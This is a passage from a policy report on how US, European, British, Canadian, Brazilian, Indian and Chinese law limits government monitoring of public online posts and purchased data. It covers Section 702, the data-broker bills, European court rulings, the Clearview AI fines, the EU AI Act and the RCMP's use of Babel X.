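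The public cannot check how the strictest safeguards work. The FBI did not allow the Board to publish its sections on Clearview AI, ZeroFox, Babel Street and the FBI's own in-house tools. The withheld sections on the three commercial products cover what the products do, how employees use them, what safeguards apply and what the FBI keeps. The White House, executive agencies including the FBI, and Congress received the full report.

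### Bills to close the data-broker gap

Congress has tried for five years to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. A bipartisan group introduced the main bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in 2021 (Bowman and Dwyer, 2026, *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data*). The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass its own version, which limits Montana's agencies but not federal ones.

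Supporters have since sought a narrower ban through a spending bill. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar the FBI and three other law enforcement agencies from spending federal money on the personal data of people living or traveling in the United States, according to the Office of Rep. Adriano Espaillat's *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole* (2026). The committee vote did not make the ban law, and a limit in a spending bill normally lasts only as long as that year's funding. The ban also would not cover Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

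In August a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking the Senate to pass the main bill. Its letter, EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), objected to a new multi-year contract that gives the immigration agency access to CLEAR, a records database the FBI had stopped using the previous October.

### The fight over Section 702

The data-broker bills have become tied to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which is not an open-source program. It let intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Agencies also collect those foreigners' messages with Americans, which the FBI can search for an American's name without a warrant. Because the government badly wants the law renewed, groups such as the Project On Government Oversight, in *Closing the Data Broker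 Loophole*, want Congress to add limits on data purchases to the renewal.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court authorizations remain in effect until their own expiry dates. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, says the court approved the latest authorizations on March 17, 2026, for one year. Once they expire, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

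The government says that the Section 702 program is vital and contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. It also says that the FBI now searches its data for Americans much less often. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Critics reply that the FBI still approves its own searches, and more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress in November to require a court order for them. A House amendment to require a warrant failed in April 2024 on a tie of 212 to 212.

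The FBI can count its searches for Americans in the Section 702 database, but it has published no comparable total for the commercial tools it uses in open-source work. A yearly total would reveal much less about individuals than the permanent log of searches that the FBI wants to avoid.

By late 2026 the dispute had moved to the annual defense bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported on November 18 that members of both parties wanted to restore Section 702 before the new Congress took office, and that House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the bill. Two days later, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) described efforts by two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, to renew it before then. Opponents would rather wait,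 because the incoming Democratic majority would probably demand changes. If Congress renews the law without those changes, supporters of the data-broker bills will lose their best opportunity to bargain for a limit on data purchases.

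## What limits do European and British law place on it?

In Europe, an agency that collects public posts may be invading someone's privacy even though anyone could have read them. If it systematically gathers and stores what a person has said or done in public, it needs a law that allows this and a good enough reason. The European Union's data protection laws apply to companies and police forces but not to national security services, which each country regulates for itself.

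### When public information becomes private life

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. The Convention is a treaty among 46 countries, separate from the European Union. People who get no remedy in their own country's courts can take a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

The leading case on public information is *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), which involved a paper file. Aurel Rotaru discovered that the intelligence service held a file on his political activities as a student half a century earlier. It wrongly listed him as a member of a far-right movement; the actual member was another man with the same name. The government argued that Article 8 did not apply because a person's political activities belong to public life. The Court held that public information can become part of private life once the authorities systematically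 collect and store it, especially when it concerns the distant past. Romania lost because its law set no limits on what information the service could record, about whom, or how long it could keep it.

In *Segerstedt-Wiberg v. Sweden* (2006), five people complained to the Court about security police files that were partly based on public sources. The Court found Swedish law clear enough and accepted that police could keep information about bomb threats against one of the five. It ruled for the other four, including a man whose file recorded that he had attended a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967.

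In *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019), police had recorded a peace campaigner in his eighties at dozens of demonstrations and kept the entries in a database on "domestic extremism". He had no criminal record. The Court accepted that police had good reason to collect the information, because he had repeatedly joined the protests of a group known for violence and crime. But it found that they had no pressing need to keep the information and no fixed date by which they had to delete it.

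*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is the case closest to modern open-source work. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. During routine internet monitoring, police found photographs and a video of him on a public Telegram channel and took screenshots. They identified him in less than two days, although the images did not give his name. They arrested him in the metro a week after the protest, and a court fined him about €283 for failing to give advance notice of it.

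Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Court accepted that they had, since the government did not otherwise explain how police identified him so quickly. American courts have given plaintiffs, such as those in *Clapper*, much less help in proving secret surveillance.

Russia had left the Convention system by the time of the judgment, so the ruling matters mainly as a precedent for the countries that remain.

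### Legality, necessity and proportionality

A government may interfere with private life only if the interference passes several tests. It must have a basis in national law, and that law must be clear enough for people to foresee how officials may use it. The interference must serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and meet a "pressing social need". It must also be proportionate, meaning the harm to privacy must not outweigh the benefit.

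The European Court of Human Rights applied these tests together in Glukhin's case. Russian law let police process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which could cover any court case. The Court strongly doubted that such a broad rule was adequate, because it did not limit who could be targeted or how police could use the results. The offense was also minor and the protest peaceful, and the images revealed Glukhin's political opinions, a kind of data that gets extra protection. The Court therefore found no pressing social need to use biometric data to identify him.

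In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights recognized that the fight against terrorism and organized crime depends heavily on modern technology, and it did not ban face recognition. Cocito (2024) reads the ruling as treating face recognition as highly intrusive but potentially lawful with detailed rules and safeguards.

A search like the one in the Oregon school example could probably pass these tests in Europe. It responds to a tip about a serious crime and covers one city, and police could delete the harmless results afterwards. The FBI's actions in the example of the car outside the Ohio church would be harder to justify, because it clears the owner but still keeps a record of his religious ties.

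The Strasbourg cases give less guidance on software that scans millions of posts and immediately discards nearly all of them. In *Glukhin*, the Court repeated its view that watching a public place through a camera that records nothing does not in itself interfere with private life, but that making a systematic or permanent record may. A government could compare its scanner to such a camera, but the comparison is weak if the vendor stores the posts or the software scores each author before discarding anything.

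### Two data protection laws and a gap

The European Union has more detailed rules of its own. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Law Enforcement Directive have both applied since 2018. Which one governs a search depends on who is searching and why:

| Who collects the posts | Main source of rules |
|---|---|
| A company, an employer or a visa office | The GDPR, which applies directly in every member state |
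| Police preventing or investigating crime | The Law Enforcement Directive, through each country's own legislation |
| A security service protecting national security | National law and the European Convention |

Neither EU law has a general exception for public information. A company that copies posts becomes responsible for the personal data in them and needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not override. It usually has to tell people that it has their data, unless contacting them would take disproportionate effort. Police may use personal data only if it is necessary for a task the law gives them.

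Both laws also contain purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Under the GDPR, a company must weigh how closely a new use relates to the original purpose, what the people concerned would expect, how sensitive the data is, and how the new use could affect them. A firm that collected posts to measure opinions of a soft drink would struggle to justify reusing them to rate job applicants.

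Police have more freedom to reuse data, and may do so for a different policing purpose if a law authorizes it and the new use is necessary and proportionate. Posts collected after a threat to a school could therefore become evidence in a drug case. This rule does little to prevent scope creep within a police force, because "preventing crime" covers most of what police do. It is more restrictive for uses outside policing, which need separate legal authority.

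### Sensitive facts that people publish themselves

Some data gets extra protection, including political opinions, religion, health, sexual orientation and biometric data that identifies someone. The GDPR forbids processing it unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Law Enforcement Directive has a similar exception, but police must also show that using the data is strictly necessary.

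The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exception narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that visiting a website does not make a person's interest in it public. Clicking "like" or "share" does so only if the user has knowingly chosen, for example through account settings, to show this to an unlimited number of people. In 2024, in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the court held that mentioning his sexual orientation at a public event did not entitle the company to use other data about it for advertising.

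Under these rulings, the woman who asked about an epilepsy drug on an open patients' forum could reasonably argue that she had not manifestly made her condition public, even though the FBI would count her post as public. The exception also does not apply when somebody else publishes the fact. A man has not made his religion public if a friend posts a photograph of him at a mosque.

AI creates a further difficulty because it can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that a partner's name was sensitive data if it indirectly revealed someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a model that infers a person's religion from their restaurant reviews and travel dates is handling sensitive data, even if no post mentions religion. Read strictly, the ruling could apply to almost any detailed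 profile, and regulators have not yet settled its limits.

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so an intelligence service can read and store posts without following either data protection law. But the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU law still applies when a government orders a phone or internet company to retain or hand over data for national security. Likewise, a broker that sells location data to an intelligence service must still follow the GDPR.

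### Fining Clearview AI

Clearview AI, which the FBI uses, shows how hard it is to enforce these rules against a foreign company. The American firm makes its collection of web photographs searchable by turning each face into a set of measurements. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they monitor the behavior of people inside it, and several regulators decided that Clearview did so:

| Country | Penalty |
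|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) |
| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million for failing to comply (2023) |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022), which Clearview challenged |

The EU penalties total €95.7 million. The regulators found that Clearview had no legal basis for its database, because people who post a photograph do not expect a company to turn it into a biometric identifier. They also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data and delete what it had.

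Clearview has no office in the EU, however, and mostly ignored these decisions. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that regulators had found no way to enforce their orders. Regulators can take action against Clearview's European users much more easily. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used the app without a proper legal basis.

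The British case concerns who is subject to the law. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In 2023 a tribunal overturned the fine because Clearview's clients were all foreign law enforcement and security agencies or their contractors, and the tribunal considered their activities beyond the law's reach. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, and Clearview appealed again. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, lists the campaign group Privacy International as an intervener. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports the group's argument that serving foreign police creates no exemption and gives the hearing dates as October 19 to 21, 2026.

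Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues its software does not monitor behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business. The first argument has some force, because a single face search is more like looking someone up than following them. But the results may show where a person was, with whom and doing what over many years, and Clearview has to keep collecting photographs to provide them. If Clearview wins, other foreign vendors could also collect the British public's photographs for sale to police abroad and stay outside British data protection law.

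### The AI Act's bans and delayed duties

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and two of them apply directly to open-source intelligence. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities.

The first forbids AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Clearview built its product this way. The ban does not cover text, so it would not stop a company from scanning billions of written posts. It is less clear whether a police force may search a face database that someone else has already built.

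The second forbids predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A system that rated every teenager in a city by neighborhood, friends and musical taste would be illegal. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A student's explicit threat is such a fact, so software could help an officer investigate its author. Because the ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, a vendor could avoid it with a system that relies mostly on profiling and adds a little other evidence.

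The category below banned systems is "high-risk" systems. It includes tools that police use to profile people during investigations or assess their risk of offending, and tools that immigration authorities use to assess security risks or examine visa and asylum applications. Developers will have to test these systems for accuracy, document how they work, and design them so that people can supervise them. Agencies will have to train the supervisors, keep logs, and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. They will also have to register the systems, with police and migration entries in a section the public cannot see.

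These duties would address several of the failures in American pilots, where agencies tested tools without deciding how accurate they had to be. But a package of amendments has delayed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The amendments are now in force, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the new schedule as the most important practical change. Public authorities may have longer for systems already in use, since the original Act gave them until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

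The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so software that is high-risk when police use it could be exempt when an intelligence service uses it.

### Dutch spies and their search tools

The Netherlands provides the best public evidence of how security services use automated open-source tools. Dutch law lets the country's civilian (AIVD) and military (MIVD) services look at public information under a general power, but they need special authorization to collect it systematically. Collection is systematic when the services can foresee that it will give them "a more or less complete view" of certain aspects of someone's private life.

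CTIVD, the independent committee that oversees both services, examined their tools between June 2020 and March 2021. *Automated OSINT* (2022) suggests that "open" no longer described what the services were searching. One query could cover hundreds of sources, including phone locations from advertising and data that hackers had stolen from social media companies. Some of the vendors' combined datasets held billions of data points. Parliament had not considered such tools when it passed the law in 2017, and the committee asked for clearer legislation.

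The services had carefully checked whether the tools were useful and whether using them might expose staff or operations, but not how the tools would affect people's rights, which they should have assessed in advance. They also did not understand the software and its sources well enough to comply with the law. The committee found some good practice. Staff compared doubtful results with other sources, and neither service acted against anyone solely because of a search result.

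Even the test for systematic collection proved hard to apply. The policy of AIVD, the civilian service, was that a single search for a target's name was never systematic. CTIVD pointed out that with these tools, one search might return enough to reveal a large part of someone's private life. The military service used the special power 73 times with automated tools, and AIVD used it once. Most of the difference arose because AIVD was still testing the tools and used them less, but its narrow reading of "systematic" could also have kept its number down.

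The services did not always log ordinary searches that found nothing, so the committee could not check whether the services had asked for authorization when they should have. A service could keep a full log itself, which would avoid the FBI's worry about vendors storing the FBI's searches.

In October 2023, CTIVD's *Uitkomsten pilot afweging tools OSINT* (2023) reported to the interior minister that the services had adopted a method for assessing legal risks but still had not dealt with those risks for every tool. The committee gave the services twelve weeks to produce a complete list of their tools and apply the method to each one.

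On August 28, 2026, the government opened a public consultation on a replacement for the 2017 law. The main reason for the change is to let the services recognize threats faster and better, according to Rijksoverheid's *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (2026). The draft, *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, would require the services to record their use of operational powers, bulk data and high-risk algorithms. This could fix the logging problem, but a later decree would specify which actions they must record.

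CTIVD (2026) and the body that reviews the services' most intrusive methods in advance agreed in a joint response that threats to the country had grown, but called the bill "not in balance". They questioned whether its provisions on bulk data and AI were necessary and proportionate. They also objected that it would weaken independent review or move it to a later stage, and let ministers delegate more decisions to the services.

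### Germany and the Nordic countries

Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view to the Strasbourg court in 2008. It held that officials do not interfere with anyone's rights merely by reading public web pages, but that they might if they deliberately compile, store and analyze what they find.

In 2023 the same court reviewed laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to search and connect their databases. Hesse was using a platform from the American company Palantir. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse about seven months to rewrite its own. It reasoned that the analysis can intrude on privacy even if police lawfully collected every record, because software can produce new knowledge about people, including people nobody suspects. Police need a stronger reason when the analysis uses more data or more open-ended methods. For the most intrusive analysis,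 they need signs of a specific danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold if they strictly limit the data and the methods.

The ruling turned the aggregation argument into a legal rule and set out what a new law would need to be upheld. Governments have since tried to write such a law. After a deadly knife attack in Solingen in August 2024, the federal government proposed letting police analyze data automatically and compare suspects' faces with photographs on the internet. The upper house blocked that bill, and the next government revived both ideas in 2025. Supporters say police should be able to do what any amateur with a face search website can do. Critics reply that a quick search of the whole internet requires a ready-made database of faces, and that the AI Act bans building one by untargeted scraping.

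Norway has gone further in allowing bulk collection. A law passed in 2023 lets its Police Security Service store and analyze large amounts of openly available information for intelligence assessments, without having to suspect each person in the data. The government argued that the service could not spot emerging threats if it had to start from a known suspect. Norway's data protection authority warned that people might speak less freely online. In 2025 Denmark's government proposed letting its security service use machine learning to analyze large datasets, including open sources. Human rights experts there raised similar objections.

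Whether Dutch law requires authorization depends on how much a search will reveal about an individual. That test suits an inquiry into a named target but works poorly when a service copies an entire forum before knowing whom it is looking for. The Norwegian law explicitly covers this kind of copying, but as a result it allows the service to hold posts from a great many harmless people.

### When British police need authorization

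British police must consider getting authorization when they secretly watch someone online. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 covers "directed surveillance", which is covert, forms part of a specific investigation, and is likely to obtain private information about a person. A senior officer can approve it, normally for three months, if it is necessary and proportionate. A local council also needs a magistrate's approval. An officer who forms a relationship with the target online, for instance by chatting under a false name, needs a different, stricter authorization.

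Under the government's code of practice, an officer who searches for a name to see whether someone has an online presence is unlikely to need authorization. If the officer then decides to monitor the person's social media profile, or copies information from it into a record, the officer should consider getting authorization. Repeated visits, building a profile of someone's lifestyle, and combining posts with other records are also signs that authorization may be needed. The code applies even to people who leave their privacy settings off, because they probably did not publish their posts for covert investigators to use. This reasoning is close to Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity and very different from the FBI's reliance on account settings.

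The Act does not require authorization for general monitoring for themes, trends or signs of crime if it is not part of a specific investigation. British police could therefore have tracked rising anger online before the 2024 riots without a surveillance authorization, although data protection and human rights law would still have applied. The poor staffing and technology that inspectors found explain the weak warnings better than any legal obstacle does. Because of this exception, the Act restricts an officer who repeatedly reads one suspect's page much more than it restricts the use of software that reads everyone's.

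### Datasets with "low or no" expectation of privacy

Britain's intelligence agencies have separate rules for bulk personal datasets, which mostly describe people who are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the agencies. An agency normally needs a warrant from a government minister, and a Judicial Commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve the warrant.

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 made it easier for British intelligence agencies to use datasets in which people have a low or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The government's examples included news articles, academic papers and official records. The agencies wanted the change because they had needed a full warrant for material, including data for training AI models, that a university or company could download freely. An independent review by David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House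 of Lords, supported the change in 2023.

To decide whether a dataset qualifies, an agency considers the nature of the data, whether the people in it made it public or consented to its publication, whether an editor or someone following professional standards controlled its publication, how widely known the data is, and whether others have already used it. If the dataset qualifies, the head of the agency, or someone acting for them, can authorize its use without a minister's approval.

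A newspaper archive would qualify easily. A collection of public social media posts is harder to classify, because the authors published them but no editor checked them, and most are known only to a few friends. Critics of the law feared that agencies would treat such collections as low in privacy simply because anyone could see them, an approach that would be hard to reconcile with *Rotaru*.

A Judicial Commissioner must normally approve each authorization, which gives some protection against a loose reading of the test. But the commissioner can approve a category of datasets for a year, and the agency can then add new datasets to that category without asking again.

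## How do Canada, Brazil, India and China treat it?

Canada has strict rules for companies that gather public posts, but its national police declined to check properly whether their supplier followed those rules. Brazil's Supreme Court has banned the government from keeping files on lawful political activity. India's government dropped a monitoring plan after judges questioned it, and Parliament later left most public posts out of the country's privacy law. Chinese law requires platforms to take part in monitoring.

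### Canada: who checks the supplier?

In 2014 a gunman in Moncton, New Brunswick, killed three officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. People posted about the attack as it happened, but there were more posts than the police could use. A review recommended that the force learn to monitor social media in real time, and in 2016 the RCMP started Project Wide Awake, a program for buying the tools to do so.

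The RCMP released its records on Project Wide Awake only after Canada's information commissioner ordered it to, according to The Tyee's *RCMP Web Surveillance Methods Blasted Privacy Commissioner* (2024). The Tyee's earlier reporting led a member of Parliament to complain to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, whose findings appear in *Investigation of the RCMP’s collection of open-source information under Project Wide Awake* (2024).

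The Commissioner examined two products. Social Studio, a marketing tool, let officers save social media searches and rerun them automatically. The RCMP had skipped the required privacy impact assessment, but it trained users, controlled accounts and audited searches. A sample of those searches showed no use outside police work, and the Commissioner found no unlawful collection.

Babel X, which the FBI also uses, caused more concern because it gives customers access to many other companies' databases as well as public posts. Under Canada's Privacy Act, a federal body may collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of its programs or activities. The Commissioner reads this to mean that police may not collect information from a company that broke the law to get it. PIPEDA, Canada's private-sector privacy law, generally requires a company to have people's consent. It exempts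 "publicly available" information, but only in listed categories such as phone directories and court records. The Commissioner has repeatedly found that social media profiles do not qualify. The law may therefore bar a vendor from copying and selling a post that an officer could lawfully read.

The RCMP argued that PIPEDA was irrelevant because the RCMP collected nothing from Babel X. Officers who found a post there would open the original site in a separate window and copy the post from it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this argument, since officers knew what to copy only because Babel X had shown it to them.

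The force had also promised in 2021, after a dispute over its use of Clearview AI, to assess how its suppliers collect data. Its assessment for Babel X was a yes-or-no checklist of what each supplier's privacy policy contained, which covered dozens of sources and identified no risks. Yet one source advertised that about 60% of its data came from places that require a login, and warned in its license that some results might be illegal for the customer to possess. The RCMP described another as "infiltrating and maintaining access to closed sources". Babel Street would not tell the Commissioner which sources its customers could search, citing trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements.

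The Commissioner made four recommendations and could not force the RCMP to follow any of them:

| Recommendation | The RCMP's reply |
|---|---|
| Fix within 12 months the weaknesses that the force's own privacy assessment had found | Would not commit to the deadline |
| Stop collecting from Babel X sources that require a login until the force has thoroughly reviewed whether each one complies with Canadian privacy law | Refused, saying it had reviewed Babel X enough |
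| Check other monitoring tools in the same way | Said its review program covers new tools, and made no promise about existing ones |
| Publish a detailed description of its open sources and what it uses them for | Agreed to update its descriptions, but probably only in general terms |

The RCMP said it had no authority to investigate contracts between Babel Street and its suppliers, and that trying might get it sued. The Commissioner wanted the force to find out what each supplier collected, how, from where and on what legal basis, which is roughly what a careful buyer of any sensitive product would ask. He had not asked for audits of dozens of foreign companies, which a police force could not easily carry out.

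The Commissioner could not determine whether Babel X's data was unlawful, because neither the RCMP nor the vendor would or could answer his questions. He did find one definite breach in the RCMP's public index of the personal information it holds, which did not mention social media, the dark web or the internet. The RCMP may have done more since then, as its *2024-2025 Annual Report to Parliament* lists a privacy impact assessment on collecting open-source information from the internet.

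### Canada's clause on public information

Bill C-22, which is close to becoming law, would make it easier for Canadian police to defend this kind of collection. The bill mainly concerns "lawful access", meaning police access to data held by phone and internet companies. The House of Commons version, published by the Parliament of Canada, also has a short clause stating that police need no warrant to "receive, obtain and act on any information that is available to the public".

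The government presents this as a clarification. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Bykovets* that people can reasonably expect privacy in their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. That left some police unsure what other information they needed permission to use. The Department of Justice Canada's *Proposed changes to laws on timely access to information* compares public web pages to a phone book or a business card, which officers have always been free to read.

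The comparison works better for a shop's contact page than for a stolen customer database posted online, which is also available to anyone who knows where to look. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada pointed out that the bill does not define public information, and recommended copying the definition in the law that governs the country's electronic spy agency. That definition excludes anything in which a person in Canada has a reasonable expectation of privacy.

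The Canadian Civil Liberties Association and Citizen Lab, a university research group, also object that if "available to the public" includes data for sale, police could buy what they would otherwise need a warrant to get (Citizen Lab and CCLA, 2026). Their purchases might also encourage brokers to collect data nobody had wanted before. The clause does not mention purchased data, and it begins with "for greater certainty", a phrase drafters normally use to confirm existing law. A court could therefore decide that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches still applies to purchases. Police would probably rely on the broader reading until a court did so.

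The Senate passed the bill 58 to 6 on December 3, 2026, and returned it to the Commons with amendments (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). Debate there focused on encryption and on forcing companies to keep records of their users' communications and locations. Only three amendments passed over the sponsor's objections, and none of them concerned public information (Geist, 2026, *Doubling Down on Metadata*). The most important would require ministers to be satisfied that each duty they impose on a company is necessary and proportionate, but it would not apply to an officer reading or buying public data. If the bill becomes law, the public-information clause will take effect a year later.

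### Brazil: a ban based on purpose

In July 2020 the Brazilian journalist Rubens Valente revealed that a unit of the Justice Ministry had compiled a secret dossier on opponents of President Jair Bolsonaro. It listed 579 federal and state security employees, mostly police officers whom the ministry linked to an "anti-fascist" movement, and three university professors. Brasil de Fato reported that the dossier contained names, photographs and social media addresses, and that the ministry had shared it with other public bodies. Much of this was open-source work, since many of those listed had signed public manifestos or posted under their own names.

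The ministry had some reason to pay attention to police officers who organize politically, because they carry guns. In April 2020, a prosecutor in the state of Rio Grande do Norte had asked for an inquiry into whether a self-styled "Anti-Fascist Brigade" was an illegal paramilitary group. But a suspicion about one group could not explain a national list that included professors.

The opposition party Rede Sustentabilidade challenged the dossier in ADPF 722. An ADPF is a legal action in which certain bodies, including any party with a seat in Congress, can ask the Supreme Court directly to stop a violation of basic constitutional rules. Nobody on the list had to prove a personal injury, the requirement on which the American activists lost in *Laird v. Tatum*.

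On August 20, 2020, the court voted 9–1 to order the ministry to stop producing and sharing such reports. Congresso em Foco reported that Justice Cármen Lúcia, who led the case, said neither the state nor private individuals may compile dossiers against anyone. Conectas, a human rights group that argued before the court, notes that the majority considered the dossier itself unconstitutional.

The court confirmed the order in its final judgment in May 2022. The ministry may not produce or share information on the personal lives, political choices or civic activities of people who are lawfully expressing themselves, meeting or associating. The ban protects the anti-fascist officers, the professors and anyone else acting lawfully in these ways, so a later government could not use the same methods against right-wing officers.

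Under the ruling, whether officials may collect information depends on their purpose and whom the information is about, not on whether the posts were public. Police may still search public posts to investigate a suspected crime. This test avoids the American argument over whether a public post can be private. But an agency watching for violence at a demonstration has to look at many lawful posts before it knows which ones matter, and the court did not set rules on how long the agency may keep them or what software it may use.

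Brazil's general data protection law, passed in 2018, largely exempts public security and criminal investigation and leaves them to a separate law. A commission of legal experts gave Congress a draft of that law in 2020, but Congress had not passed one as of 2025. In 2021, the Justice Ministry held a tender for software to search open sources, social media and the dark web, and rights groups asked the federal audit court to intervene.

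Brazil's Supreme Court could rule on the Justice Ministry's dossier because a journalist had found it, but a ruling about one ministry could not reveal what other agencies were doing. In June 2025, federal police concluded that officials in the national intelligence agency had illegally spied on judges, journalists and politicians during Bolsonaro's presidency, partly with a program that located phones.

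### India: a plan withdrawn and a law with wide exemptions

In 2017 the Supreme Court of India held that privacy is a fundamental right. The government may limit this right only through a law, for a legitimate aim and in a proportionate way. The first major test for social media monitoring came within a year.

On April 25, 2018, India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting published a tender for a "Social Media Communication Hub". The ministry wanted software that could analyze large volumes of data from many platforms in real time, according to SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group. exchange4media's *Social Media Communications Hub proposal withdrawn* describes a tool to crawl the web and monitor social media and messages. In the tender, the ministry also asked how officials could shape public opinion and encourage nationalist feeling, which has little to do with finding threats.

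Mahua Moitra, an opposition politician, challenged the plan in court. At a hearing on July 13, the judges said it would be "like creating a surveillance state", as Scroll.in's *Social media hub* reported, and asked the government to respond. LiveLaw also reported a remark that the government seemed to want to tap citizens' WhatsApp messages. The government withdrew the tender on August 3, and the court closed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

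Critics of monitoring got the result they wanted, but the case set no precedent. The court never ruled on whether monitoring public posts in bulk infringes privacy or which law could authorize it, and a judge's comment at a hearing is not binding. Another ministry or a state police force could therefore start a similar project without violating any order.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so it leaves those questions unanswered. The Act gives the example of a blogger who reveals personal details while giving her views on social media. A company that copies her posts has no duties under the Act, whereas in Europe publishing sensitive data yourself removes only its extra protection, and the rest of the law still applies. The Act also would not cover a post by the woman who asks about her epilepsy drug on an open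 patients' forum. It does cover a photograph of her that a friend posted, but software copying millions of pages can seldom tell who first published what.

State bodies can also avoid the Act's duties when data is not public. The central government can exempt any state agency entirely, for reasons that include security and public order. Even without an exemption, most of the duties do not apply to processing needed to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Police cannot ask a suspect for consent, but a full exemption also removes duties that would not hinder an investigation, such as keeping the data secure. Under rules published in November 2025, most of the Act takes effect in May 2027, so for now the constitutional right is the main limit on the government.

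Several AI projects are going ahead in the meantime:

- **Suicide alerts.** Meta's software flags posts that suggest someone may harm themselves and alerts police in Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state. Police there say they have saved more than 1,000 lives since 2023. Nobody can know how many of those people would have died, but an alert about one person in danger, followed by a visit, is among the easiest uses of monitoring to defend.
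- **Investigation software.** In December 2025 Microsoft announced that the state of Maharashtra would extend an AI assistant for investigators from 23 police stations to all 1,100. It reads case documents in several languages and suggests next steps.
- **Linked records.** The National Intelligence Grid, which India planned after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, connects agencies to bank, travel and phone records. In December 2025 The Hindu reported that officials had linked it to a population register covering about 1.19 billion residents, and that its software can work out which records belong to the same person.

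The intelligence grid holds mainly official and commercial records. If an agency added social media accounts, the software could link them to named people and their families, and the 2023 Act would not prevent this where people had made the accounts public themselves.

### China: monitoring as a legal duty

Chinese officials call the monitoring of public opinion *yuqing*. State media, universities and private companies sell it as a service. Software gathers posts and sorts them by topic and mood, and analysts write reports for officials. In 2013 the state-run Beijing News estimated that two million people did this work.

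China's online monitoring serves a wider purpose than finding violent people. In a study published in 2013, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors often left up harsh criticism of officials, but they tended to remove posts about events that might bring crowds onto the streets, even if the posts supported the government. Controls have tightened since then, so criticism that survived at the time might not survive today.

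Several Chinese laws make companies responsible for much of the monitoring. Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, platforms must verify users' real identities, stop banned content from spreading, keep records of it and report it. They must also give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the law's penalties. Under rules from 2018, services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must assess their own security risks and report to the authorities. The National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to support intelligence work.

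These duties remove most of the steps that make identification difficult elsewhere. An FBI analyst with only a username has to guess who owns the account or use legal process to find out, while Chinese police can get the name from the platform, which had to verify it.

On paper, China's privacy law protects public posts better than India's does. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, anyone using information that a person has made public must stay within a "reasonable" scope, and needs consent if the use would greatly affect that person. State bodies must stay within their legal powers. But the police have broad powers, and no court or regulator independent of the Communist Party can enforce these limits against them.

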